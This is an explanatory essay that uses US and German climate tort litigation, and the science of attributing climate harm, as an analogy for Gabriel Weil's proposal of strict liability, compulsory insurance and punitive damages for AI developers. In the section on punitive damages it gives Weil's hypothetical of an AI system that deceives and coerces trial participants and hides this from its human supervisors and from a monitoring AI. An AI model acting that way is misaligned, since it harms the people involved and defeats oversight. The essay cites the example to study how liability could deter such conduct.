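# Climate tort litigation as an analogy for liability over catastrophic AI risk

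## What a tort suit must prove, and Boulder's case against Exxon and Suncor

In climate tort litigation, cities, counties and states sue fossil-fuel companies to make them pay for the local costs of climate change. American governments began filing many of these suits in 2017. Tort law developed around cases such as collisions, fires and polluted wells, where it is clear how one party harmed another. But climate change has an enormous number of sources, and its harms develop over decades.

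Legal scholars have since drawn on these suits to ask whether companies developing artificial intelligence should pay for the risks they impose on others, including the risk of catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, the leading scholar among them, uses climate change mainly as a contrast, arguing that tort law fits AI better than it fits greenhouse gases. To judge that comparison, readers need to know what a plaintiff in a tort suit must prove. The suit that Boulder, Colorado, filed against Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 illustrates most of these requirements. It is now before the US Supreme Court, which could end it and dozens of similar suits before any jury hears the evidence.

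### What a plaintiff has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue. The most familiar tort is negligence, where the plaintiff has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A plaintiff can easily prove all four against a driver who hit a parked car while reading a text message. They are much harder to prove against a company that sold petrol in Ohio in 1995 when the harm is a wildfire in Colorado 25 years later.

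Causation has two parts. But-for causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to that conduct, which courts often judge by what the defendant could have foreseen. Foreseeability is easier for Boulder to show, since it alleges that the companies knew what burning their fuel would do. But-for causation is harder, because the fire season might look much the same without any one producer's oil. Every producer can make this argument, so under the but-for test none of them may count as a cause of a harm they caused together. Courts sometimes avoid this problem by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is presumably why Boulder's lawyers wrote of the companies' "substantial role". Scientists approach the same problem through attribution, which means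 estimating how much of a harm, or of its probability, is due to a given source.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused whether or not it was careless, so the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting and, in most states, to some defective products. A plaintiff can plead both negligence and strict liability. Honolulu alleged both negligent and strict-liability failure to warn in a climate suit much like Boulder's, as the Colorado Supreme Court recounted in *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025).

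The choice between negligence and strict liability changes what a company pays. Suppose a plant has a one in a hundred chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours $200 million, an expected loss of $2 million a year. A safety system costing $500,000 a year would halve that loss. Under negligence, the owner installs the system because a court weighing cost against benefit would find it careless not to. If an accident happens anyway, the owner owes the neighbours nothing, so they still bear an expected loss of $1 million a year. Under strict liability, the owner installs the system and also pays for the remaining accidents, so the price of the plant's products reflects that $1 million.

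Economists call that leftover $1 million an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction and that its price doesn't include. The main economic argument for liability is that it makes the company bear this cost. Compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiff's loss, achieve this if victims sue, win and collect, but often they don't. This is one reason for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish or deter. A company that expects to pay for only one harm in three will take too little care unless it must pay three times the loss in that one case.

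### What Boulder alleges

The plaintiffs make the argument about externalities mostly in terms of taxpayers and fairness. Boulder County argued in *U.S. Supreme Court decides to hear climate case against ExxonMobil and Suncor* (2026) that rising climate costs should not fall on taxpayers alone. The county, the City of Boulder and San Miguel County sued Exxon Mobil and three Suncor companies in April 2018. The trial court dismissed one of the three, Suncor Energy, Inc., for lack of jurisdiction over it. San Miguel County's claims are now on hold in a separate Denver case.

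Boulder alleges that Exxon and Suncor produced, refined, marketed and sold fossil fuels at levels they knew would alter the climate, and misled the public about the danger for decades. The plaintiffs bring five claims based on these allegations. The first is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as safety or health. Boulder names rights to use parks and public spaces, to public health and to safe travel. A local government is a natural plaintiff for this claim because the injured right belongs to the public. The second claim, private nuisance, covers interference with Boulder's use of its own land. The third is trespass, which here concerns floodwater, fire, hail, wind and invasive species entering Boulder's land, rather than people. The fourth, unjust enrichment, is strictly a claim for restitution rather than a tort. Boulder argues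 that the companies kept the profits while it bore the costs. The last claim is civil conspiracy, an alleged agreement with unnamed others to keep fuel use high while misrepresenting its effects.

The plaintiffs want money for the past and future costs of fighting and preventing wildfires, repairing and replacing flood drainage, coping with drought, and fixing public buildings. The Department of Justice, which backs the companies, says in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2026) that the plaintiffs put the property damage alone in the billions of dollars. They do not ask any court to stop oil sales or cap emissions.

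How much of the case is about selling fuel and how much is about lying matters at every later stage, especially for causation. If the wrong is production, a court has to ask whether a competitor would have sold as much oil in its place had Exxon left its own in the ground. If the wrong is deception, the court has to ask how much less fuel people would have burned had the company told the truth. Both questions are hard, and the second requires a theory of how voters, regulators and drivers respond to bad news. Boulder once had a claim under Colorado's consumer protection statute that was confined to deceptive trade practices within the state. The trial court dismissed it because Boulder had not pleaded the deception in enough detail, but gave Boulder leave to try again.

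### Why the suit rests on state law

Most American tort law is state law. The US Supreme Court decided in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) that there is no general federal common law, so federal judges cannot write their own national rules of negligence. They kept the power to make law in a few areas, including pollution that crosses state lines. In *Illinois v. Milwaukee* (1972) the Court recognised a federal common law of nuisance for interstate water pollution. Congress passed a comprehensive water statute later that year, and in 1981 the Court held that the statute had displaced the judge-made law.

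The early climate suits failed in the same way. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the plaintiffs used the federal common law of nuisance to seek cuts in power companies' carbon dioxide emissions. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, had displaced that law too. In 2012 a federal appeals court applied the holding against Kivalina, an Alaskan village that sought damages rather than emissions cuts. New York City then sued Chevron and other oil companies under state law, and in 2021 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the suit. It reasoned that federal common law would once have governed such a claim and excluded state law, that the Clean Air Act had since displaced the federal common law, and that this displacement did not revive state law. That reasoning leaves a city with no climate tort claim under either federal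 common law or state law.

Boulder's suit depends on that reasoning being wrong. The companies spent about five years trying to move the case into federal court and lost. Their remaining defence at this stage is preemption, the argument that federal law overrides state law. Preemption has a stricter test than the displacement of federal common law, as the UCLA law professor Alejandro Camacho explains in a guide to the case on the blog Legal Planet. Congress displaces federal common law, which is made by judges, just by addressing the subject, but it preempts state law only if it has clearly shown that it intends to.

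### The Colorado ruling of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled for Boulder by five votes to two. Justice Gabriel, writing for the majority, treated the displaced federal common law as no longer in force and asked only whether the Clean Air Act preempts the claims. The Act contains no clause preempting tort suits. It does not occupy the whole field, since it leaves states a large role and has two savings clauses that preserve state rules and common-law remedies. A company can also obey the Act and still pay damages, so the claims do not conflict with it. Gabriel added that Boulder was suing producers over the fuel they made and sold, whereas the old federal cases concerned polluters' own emissions. The majority did not say whether Boulder's claims would succeed at trial. Raymond (2025) reported in *Colorado top court allows Boulder to sue Exxon, Suncor over climate change*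 that this was only the second time a state supreme court had let such a suit go forward.

Justice Samour, dissenting, argued that the majority had asked the wrong question because interstate pollution was never a matter for state law. In his view, the plaintiff should have to show that the Clean Air Act authorises the claim, and the Act does not authorise it. He also denied that the case was only about money. He reasoned that the companies' sales are linked to Boulder's fires only through the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and that the complaint asks for abatement of the hazards as well as compensation.

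The dissent's best point comes from the economics of tort. In a 1959 case that both sides in Colorado discussed, the US Supreme Court described the duty to pay compensation as "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". If that is right, a large enough award regulates the oil industry, whatever the plaintiffs call it. Gabriel replied that a suit is not regulation merely because it may affect how companies behave, since otherwise federal law would preempt many ordinary tort claims. That seems correct as doctrine, but it is awkward for advocates of liability, because the more effectively damages make companies bear their externalities, the more those damages resemble the regulation that Congress may have reserved to a federal agency.

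### The argument in Washington

On 23 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) on two questions. The first, raised by the companies, is whether federal law precludes state-law claims for injuries allegedly caused by the effect of interstate and international emissions on the global climate. The second, added by the justices, is whether the Court has jurisdiction. Federal statute generally lets it review only final judgments of state courts, and the Colorado courts have not yet held a trial. The Constitution also requires that Boulder could have sued in federal court, which means showing an injury traceable to the defendants. Camacho thinks Boulder might struggle to show that. Oddly, weak evidence of causation would then help Boulder, because a dismissal on this ground would send the case back to Colorado.

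The Court heard argument on 5 October. Kannon Shanmugam, for the companies, warned that a win for Boulder would let some 90,000 municipalities make energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). The Department of Justice had argued in its brief that almost all the conduct took place outside Colorado, much of it in foreign countries where it was presumably lawful. It said Colorado could no more impose liability for that conduct than Oregon could penalise the world's cruise lines for spreading a pandemic that fills Oregon's hospitals. It also said such suits undercut American diplomatic opposition to international schemes of climate liability and compensation.

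This argument has some merit even for a reader who wants polluters to pay. Damages correct an externality if they add up to roughly the harm done. But when dozens of courts each set damages for a local share of one global harm, under different rules and against whichever producers the plaintiffs chose, nobody is responsible for the total. It could be far too high, as the department fears, or close to zero if most plaintiffs fail to prove causation.

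Kevin Russell, representing Boulder, replied that the case concerns deception and producers, not emissions. Russell said state law has always applied to people who cause harm from a distance, such as a New Yorker who defames a Boulder resident on national television, or a Californian who releases a computer or biological virus that causes mass damage in Colorado. Russell added that nobody had thought only federal law could provide a remedy in such cases. Camacho, who also favours Boulder's side, points to *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), which the companies' briefs did not mention. In that case, the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar an award of punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though federal regulators had sole authority over nuclear safety.

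The justices pushed back on the companies' broadest claim, that the structure of the Constitution alone forbids these suits. Justice Kagan asked what text and precedent supported that claim, and likened Boulder's suit to earlier ones against tobacco and opioid makers, according to *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts could not see how Boulder's suit differed from other cases that the Court had let proceed in state courts, according to *The Supreme Court justices weren’t buying some of Big Oil’s arguments* (Sanders, 2026), a report from an outlet tied to the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns for such suits.

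Boulder had a harder time over the Clean Air Act. Justice Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" treating interstate air and water pollution as a federal matter. One of the stronger precedents is *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), where the Court refused to let Vermont landowners use Vermont nuisance law against a New York paper mill but allowed them a claim under New York's. That compromise works for one mill on one lake, but it is hard to see which state would be the source state for oil burned all over the world. Despite the tobacco comparisons, Kagan also remarked that Boulder's theory seemed to hold the companies responsible for excessive emissions, which is how the companies' own lawyers describe it. Roberts worried that if Boulder won, a municipality in every state would presumably copy its pleadings the next day, as *Boulder climate case gets boost in Supreme Court* reports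 (Oliver, 2026).

Justices Jackson and Thomas both raised the jurisdiction question. When Justice Sotomayor pressed Shanmugam on what harm the companies had suffered so far, he could name only legal fees. Justice Alito, who owns oil stock, took no part. That leaves eight justices, and a four-four tie would let the Colorado ruling stand. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. Oliver expects a decision in late June or early July.

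The ruling could affect many governments besides Boulder. The Department of Justice counts 60 states and localities that have brought near-identical suits, while Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide more than two dozen similar claims. The counts probably differ because several governments can join one suit and courts have already dismissed some suits. Middlesex County, New Jersey, filed another in the week before the argument. As of September 2026, none had reached a trial on the merits, so after almost a decade no American court has tested a city's evidence that a particular oil company caused a particular part of its losses.

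A narrow win for the companies might bar Colorado from applying its law to emissions outside the state but still let Boulder sue over deception inside it. A broad win would end nearly all the climate suits, and Camacho warns that the reasoning might extend beyond climate. Defendants could use it to argue that state tort law also cannot cover other diffuse harms that cross borders, and AI developers would be among the first to make that argument.

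## Tracing climate harm to one company: attribution studies and Lliuya v. RWE

If the Supreme Court lets Boulder's suit go ahead, Boulder will have to prove that Exxon and Suncor caused some of its losses. Seven years before Boulder sued, the Yale law professor Douglas Kysar explained in *What climate change can do about tort law* (2011) why this kind of proof would be hard. Tort law, he argued, is built around cases in which A wrongfully, directly and exclusively injures B. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from billions of people, mix in the atmosphere and do their damage decades later, often on another continent. Kysar called them "the paradigmatic anti-tort" and expected climate plaintiffs to lose even if they reached a jury.

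Kysar hoped that the suits would improve tort law, because judges who had struggled with climate change might find mass claims over tobacco or guns less daunting. In *Comment on Doug Kysar's "What Climate Change Can Do About Tort Law"*, Anderson (2012) thought this too optimistic about how law changes and doubted that courts were competent to run such a system.

Most of the difficulty comes from but-for causation. Suppose a lake floods a town once warming passes a certain point, and a thousand companies have each caused a thousandth of the warming. If the warming is well past that point, the lake would flood the town even without any one company's contribution, so no company is a but-for cause.

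The answer changes if the injury is an amount of damage rather than an event. Without one company's emissions, the water might have been a millimetre lower and the repair bill slightly smaller, and that company is a but-for cause of the difference. Much of the recent science measures such differences, but whether a court should award money for them is a legal question.

### The chain of proof

A plaintiff has to show how much a company emitted, how those emissions changed the climate, and how that change contributed to a particular loss. The emissions are the best documented of the three, because researchers can estimate them from companies' production records. *Applying Attribution* (Kysar and Soparkar 2023), a guide for judges, cites a study that traced nearly two thirds of the carbon dioxide emitted since the 1750s to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. To estimate the effect on the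 climate, scientists run a climate model with and without the company's emissions and compare the results.

The link to a particular loss is usually the weakest. Courts know the problem from asbestos cases, where a worker has to show that asbestos can cause cancer and also that it caused this worker's cancer. For extreme weather, scientists often express the answer as the fraction of attributable risk:

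1 − P0/P1

The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − P0/P1, where P1 is the probability of the event with the emissions and P0 is its probability without them. If warming raised the yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 3%, the fraction is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. Over a long period, about two in three floods would not have happened without the warming, though nobody can tell which ones.

A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm (a probability above one half). The fraction passes one half when the emissions more than double the probability of the event, as they do for the flood in this example. Real estimates can be too wide to settle the question. Kysar and Soparkar report that scientists found climate change had made the 2021 floods in western Europe between 1.2 and 9 times more likely, which puts the fraction anywhere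 from 17% to 89%.

This fraction also covers all warming, but a court is judging one company. Suppose the company caused 1% of the warming and raised the flood risk in proportion. Without its emissions, the yearly chance of a flood would have been 2.98% instead of 3%, so the company's own fraction is about 0.7%. No oil company comes close to one half on this calculation.

### Two studies of the largest producers

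Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, tried to trace the path from emissions to lost income for 111 fossil-fuel producers. They used a simplified climate model to estimate global temperatures with and without each producer's carbon dioxide and methane. They then used patterns from 80 simulations by larger climate models to estimate how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year had become because of those emissions. Finally, they used the relationship between past heat and economic growth to convert the extra heat into lost income.

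"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" estimates that heat caused by the emissions of 111 fossil fuel producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Exxon's emissions made the five hottest days 0.036°C hotter on average and account for $1.91 trillion of the losses, with a range of $0.77 trillion to $3.43 trillion. Relative losses were largest in the tropics and smaller in the United States and Europe.

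The estimates are less certain for single events, which many plaintiffs sue over. Callahan and Mankin attribute $28.8 billion of losses in the 2012 American heatwave to Chevron, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, their central estimate is a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range includes a gain of about $1 billion.

The totals also depend on when the counting starts. A company responsible for 5% of global emissions since 1850 would have caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses. Counting the same share from 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change, gives $2.5 trillion. A court would have to choose the start date by deciding when the company should have known about the danger, which is not a question of physics. Foreseeability would therefore affect the amount of damages.

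Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to hearing these claims, and Saad's *Attribution for Climate Torts* makes a similar case about American suits. This conclusion seems too strong for a suit like Boulder's, which asks for money for wildfires, flood drainage and damaged buildings. Callahan and Mankin's study measures income lost to heat across whole regions, and they accept that a city's costs of adapting to climate change may need different methods.

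In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues estimated probabilities instead of monetary losses. They started with 226 heatwaves that a disaster database listed for 2000 to 2023 and dropped 13 that failed statistical checks. For the other 213, they estimated how the chance of such heat depends on global temperature. They found that warming since 1850–1900 had made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019.

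The researchers then divided the increase among 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement, which together caused about half of the rise in heatwave intensity. The division is difficult because a little extra warming changes the odds of a heatwave by a different amount in a hot climate than in a cool one. The researchers removed each producer's emissions from today's climate, then added them to a climate without the other producers' emissions, and averaged the two results. The averaged shares add up more closely to the total, but only the removal matches the but-for test, so a defendant could object to the average.

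The emissions of even the smallest producer, Elgaugol, were enough to make 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the pre-industrial climate. Those heatwaves were almost impossible then, so even a small contribution can multiply their probability many times. Suppose the yearly chance of a heatwave has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred, and one company caused 1% of the rise. The company has added about 100 times the original risk, yet without it the chance today would still be 0.99%. The effects on intensity also look more modest. According to Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense*, Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

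The uncertainty is often large because the most extreme heatwaves are rare, as Scientific American pointed out. For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, Quilcaille and colleagues' central estimate is that climate change made it more than 10,000 times likelier, but the lower bound is seven times. The uncertainty matters less in court than in a journal, because a sevenfold increase is still far more than a doubling. Gaps in the data are a bigger problem for many potential plaintiffs. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves on the list were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, because reporting there is poor.

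### Producers, users and competitors

Both studies attribute the emissions from burning a fuel to its producer. Quilcaille and colleagues call this a modelling choice, and the choice accounts for most of the result, because the great majority of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its fuel. The federal appeals court that rejected New York City's suit objected that everyone who uses gas and electricity contributes to global warming. A coal mine and the power company that buys its coal could also both face claims for the same tonne of carbon dioxide, and unless courts divide the responsibility, the shares will add up to more than the harm.

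Kysar and Soparkar offer plaintiffs two replies. The first is that the industry's deception makes customers and lawmakers less responsible, as it did with tobacco. The second draws on Superfund, the federal hazardous waste cleanup program, which can charge a site's past and present owners as well as the firms that arranged to dump waste there. The tobacco reply is stronger for a tort suit, but the plaintiff must show that the deception increased fuel use. Superfund shows that charging several kinds of parties can work, but Congress created it by statute.

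Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions and hold the world oil trade constant, so they do not settle whether competitors would have replaced its oil. Their calculation is a reasonable way to measure what Exxon's fuel did to the climate, but it does not show how much cooler the world would have been without Exxon, which is closer to what a court must determine under the but-for test.

They also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels, on the grounds that customers have already paid for them and that a medicine's usefulness does not excuse its maker from warning about side effects. That is fair if the wrong is failing to warn, but a court would find the benefits harder to ignore if the wrong is producing the fuel at all.

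### Lliuya v. RWE

The German power company RWE burns fuel in its power stations, so a suit against it avoids the dispute over whether the producers or the users of fuel are responsible for emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, below the glacial lake Palcacocha. He sued RWE in 2015, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt the glacier above the lake and so increased the risk of a flood. *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), a note by the law firm Noerr, reports that he sought a declaration that RWE must pay part of the cost of protecting his house, in proportion to its share of global emissions.

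The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in December 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain if RWE had never emitted any greenhouse gases, that nobody could trace a particular harm to one emitter once the gases had mixed, and that even RWE's contribution was too small to matter. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2017), the higher regional court that heard the appeal, later recounted that the judges had also objected on procedural grounds, because Lliuya had left it to the court to estimate RWE's share instead of stating it himself.

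The Hamm court thought the claim could succeed if Lliuya proved his facts, and in November 2017 it ordered that evidence be taken. It set out a causal chain from RWE's emissions to higher local temperatures, a shrinking glacier and a lake too full for its natural dam to hold, and it required RWE's share in causing this to be measurable (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2017). The judges visited the site in 2022 and heard expert evidence in March 2025, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

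On 28 May 2025 the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025) dismissed Lliuya's appeal and refused leave to appeal further, but it accepted much of his legal argument. He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against an imminent interference with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that whoever is responsible for the interference must bear the cost of removing it, regardless of fault. Lliuya therefore did not have to prove that RWE had been careless, and he could sue before a flood occurred.

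Bird & Bird's *Germany* quotes the judges' holding that the distance between a German power station and a Peruvian house was irrelevant. The judges also considered RWE's contribution significant. They put it at 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions, or 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions, according to *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes that, in the court's view, suing one company for such a small part of the cost was not an abuse of the law.

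The claim failed because the court found a flood too unlikely to reach and damage Lliuya's house. With no imminent danger for RWE to help prevent, the court did not need to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to one. Its remarks on liability are therefore not binding, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) warns that they may influence later cases less than the publicity suggests. RWE (2025) welcomed the ruling and said that holding German companies liable for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

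The outcome depended on how one lake was likely to behave and where one house stood, and no estimate of RWE's share of global warming could have helped Lliuya on either point. The requirement of imminent danger also leaves some serious risks outside liability. A flood that is unlikely to reach any particular house can still impose a large expected loss on a city of many thousands of houses. If each owner has to show a substantial danger to their own property, the company may never pay for that expected loss.

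### Ways around but-for causation

Under the substantial-factor test, a court asks whether the defendant contributed enough to matter, even if the harm would have happened anyway. Kysar and Soparkar say that in pollution cases any contribution above a trivial one can be enough. A climate plaintiff would need a court to decide what counts as trivial for a global pollutant. German courts disagreed about the size of RWE's contribution, which the Essen court found too small and the Hamm court found significant.

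A plaintiff who wins on this test could recover far more than one defendant's share of the damages, because when several defendants cause a harm that courts cannot divide, the plaintiff can often recover all of it from any one of them. Attribution studies make this harder because they are designed to divide the harm. Better evidence of Exxon's share, for example, weakens the argument for making Exxon pay for everyone else's.

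Burman proposes a more precise test, under which a company is a cause if its emissions were a necessary part of a set of emissions sufficient to produce the harm. Suppose 100 units of emissions are enough to make a lake flood, and companies have emitted 120. The lake would have flooded without the one unit a particular company emitted, but that unit is necessary to any set of exactly 100 that includes it, so the company counts as a cause. The plaintiff would still need evidence that the combined emissions were enough to cause the flood. Burman would then have each company pay in proportion to its contribution.

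Market-share liability began with a different problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff's mother had taken a drug during pregnancy that many companies made, and nobody could tell whose pills she had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed the plaintiff to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, provided that the defendants together held a substantial share of the market. Courts have since applied the idea to groundwater pollution.

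A climate plaintiff would substitute shares of emissions for shares of sales. This fits better in one way than it did in *Sindell*, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. But every emitter contributes to a climate harm, whereas in *Sindell* one manufacturer's pills had probably done all the damage to each victim. A plaintiff would have to persuade a court to extend the rule from cases where the culprit is unidentified to cases where many companies contributed to the harm, and would probably have to sue more companies than Boulder has. Callahan and Mankin note that some jurisdictions have already limited the doctrine.

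Proportional liability, which Lliuya sought, fits the science most closely. If a flood does $300 million of damage and the fraction of attributable risk is two thirds, warming is responsible for $200 million, and a company with 0.38% of emissions would owe $760,000. The court would have to accept a claim against a company that almost certainly made no difference to whether the flood happened. It would also have to choose a starting date, decide who is responsible for emissions from burned fuel, and assume that a company's share of emissions equals its share of the harm. Callahan and Mankin warn that this assumption can fail, because the same emissions do different amounts of damage at different times.

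Awards of this size may not cover the cost of experts unless many plaintiffs share the work or sue many companies at once. According to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), no climate suit anywhere had led to liability damages by May 2025.

Small shares at least limit what any one defendant pays, which matters to courts. After the New York blackout of 1977, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on a dark staircase while fetching water and sued the power company Consolidated Edison. Earlier litigation had established the company's negligence, and there were no other suppliers to blame. New York's highest court still dismissed the claim on public policy grounds, because liability to everyone the blackout had hurt could have been enormous. Kysar and Soparkar use the case to show that courts may limit liability for a disaster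 even when they know who caused it. AI harms may therefore not be easier to litigate than climate harms, even if they are easier to trace.

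## Gabriel Weil's argument for AI liability and his contrast with climate

Gabriel Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate harms, and much of his case for liability depends on it. He came to the subject from climate policy. Before joining the law faculty at Touro University, he worked for the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he calls himself a former carbon tax advocate. He sees externalities as the problem in both fields but recommends a tax for carbon and liability for AI.

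### Why Weil would tax carbon but not AI

To tax a risk, a government has to measure it in advance. This is easy for carbon, because two tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted at the same time do the same damage whoever emits them. Economists disagree about how much damage a tonne does, but a government can pick an estimate and charge for every tonne. Suing over the same emissions is much harder, since everyone in the world has contributed to them.

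Weil thinks AI reverses both points. When someone deploys an AI system that injures particular people, those people know whom to sue. But AI risk has no taxable unit equivalent to a tonne of emissions. Two models of the same size can pose very different risks because one developer worked harder on safety, yet a tax on size would charge both developers the same. Weil told AXRP that he would rather tax misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers and users did not intend. Liability does this indirectly, since what a company pays depends on what its system does.

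The claim about tracing is a prediction, and Weil concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that tracing will not be perfect. His contrast with climate also concerns which policy works best when lawmakers can choose. Boulder does not have that choice because the United States has no federal carbon tax, so Weil's preference for a tax gives a court no reason to dismiss Boulder's suit. Weil relies less on climate in his later writing, and *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) mentions pollution only briefly, as another case where companies should pay for the harm they cause while making something useful.

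### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil's proposal combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. He was still presenting it this way in a February 2026 talk that the Berkman Klein Center advertised.

Weil wants strict liability because he thinks negligence law requires too little of AI developers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the standard safety tests but not whether it should have released the model at all. And if nobody knows how to make a model safe, the plaintiff cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil therefore argues that courts should treat frontier AI development as an abnormally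 dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) disputes this account of negligence. Courts can and do find it negligent to release something too dangerous to use, as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said of drugs in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and found none. Developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. Weil may be right about how cautious judges will be, but negligence law seems to give them more room to hold developers liable than he suggests.

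The insurance requirement would need legislation. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system's capabilities could cause and set the required coverage accordingly. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the system. Weil's main reason for the requirement is that some developers do not believe their models are dangerous, so the threat of a lawsuit will not worry them much. An insurer would charge them for the risk before anything went wrong.

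But some of the disasters that worry Weil would cost trillions of dollars, more than insurers can cover. Weil told AXRP that policies currently top out at around $10 billion, enough to pay for about a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that federal agencies use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover most of.

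### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for, or if the courts would not survive it. Compensatory damages cannot deter such harms, because a company bankrupted by a disaster would pay nothing more if the disaster were ten times worse. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, in near-miss cases, where an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far larger one.

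Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. A system with more ambitious goals might have avoided detection until it could do more damage, and the people who deployed this one could not have been sure that it would not do worse harm. Weil would make them pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

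Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the second of two forum posts on the proposal, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to this plaintiff.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, which is the probability of each catastrophe times its size, added up. The jury estimates it as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have done at the time of training or release.
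- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of the same measure over all the compensable harms.

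The elasticities are meant to keep developers from fixing only the small failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger alone. They make punitive damages small when an injury has little to do with the catastrophic risk.

In Weil's clinical trial example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so N is $2 billion. If the 100 plaintiffs account for all of CT and their injuries are equally tied to the larger risk, each receives a hundredth of N, or $20 million.

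The punitive award per plaintiff depends heavily on how many cases share the total. If the developer's conduct was expected to cause $40 million of harm across four such trials, each victim's share of CT would be 1/400 and each punitive award would be $5 million, but the developer would still pay $2 billion in total.

CT raises a harder problem, because the formula defines it as expected harm but Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. The two are equal only if the developer could expect a near miss of this size. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong this way, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million in expectation, a tenth of the risk it imposed. Using the true expected harm of $1 million for CT would correct this, but it would raise each victim's punitive award to $200 million and the total to $20 billion, about the most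 that insurers could cover.

N is also difficult to estimate. Weil suggests using tests of a model's capabilities and behaviour to estimate the probability of particular catastrophes, which would give a lower bound. The size of the harm is legally difficult to measure because wrongful-death law in almost every state ignores the value of a life to the person who lost it. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but he would like states to change the rule.

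### The 200-to-1 problem

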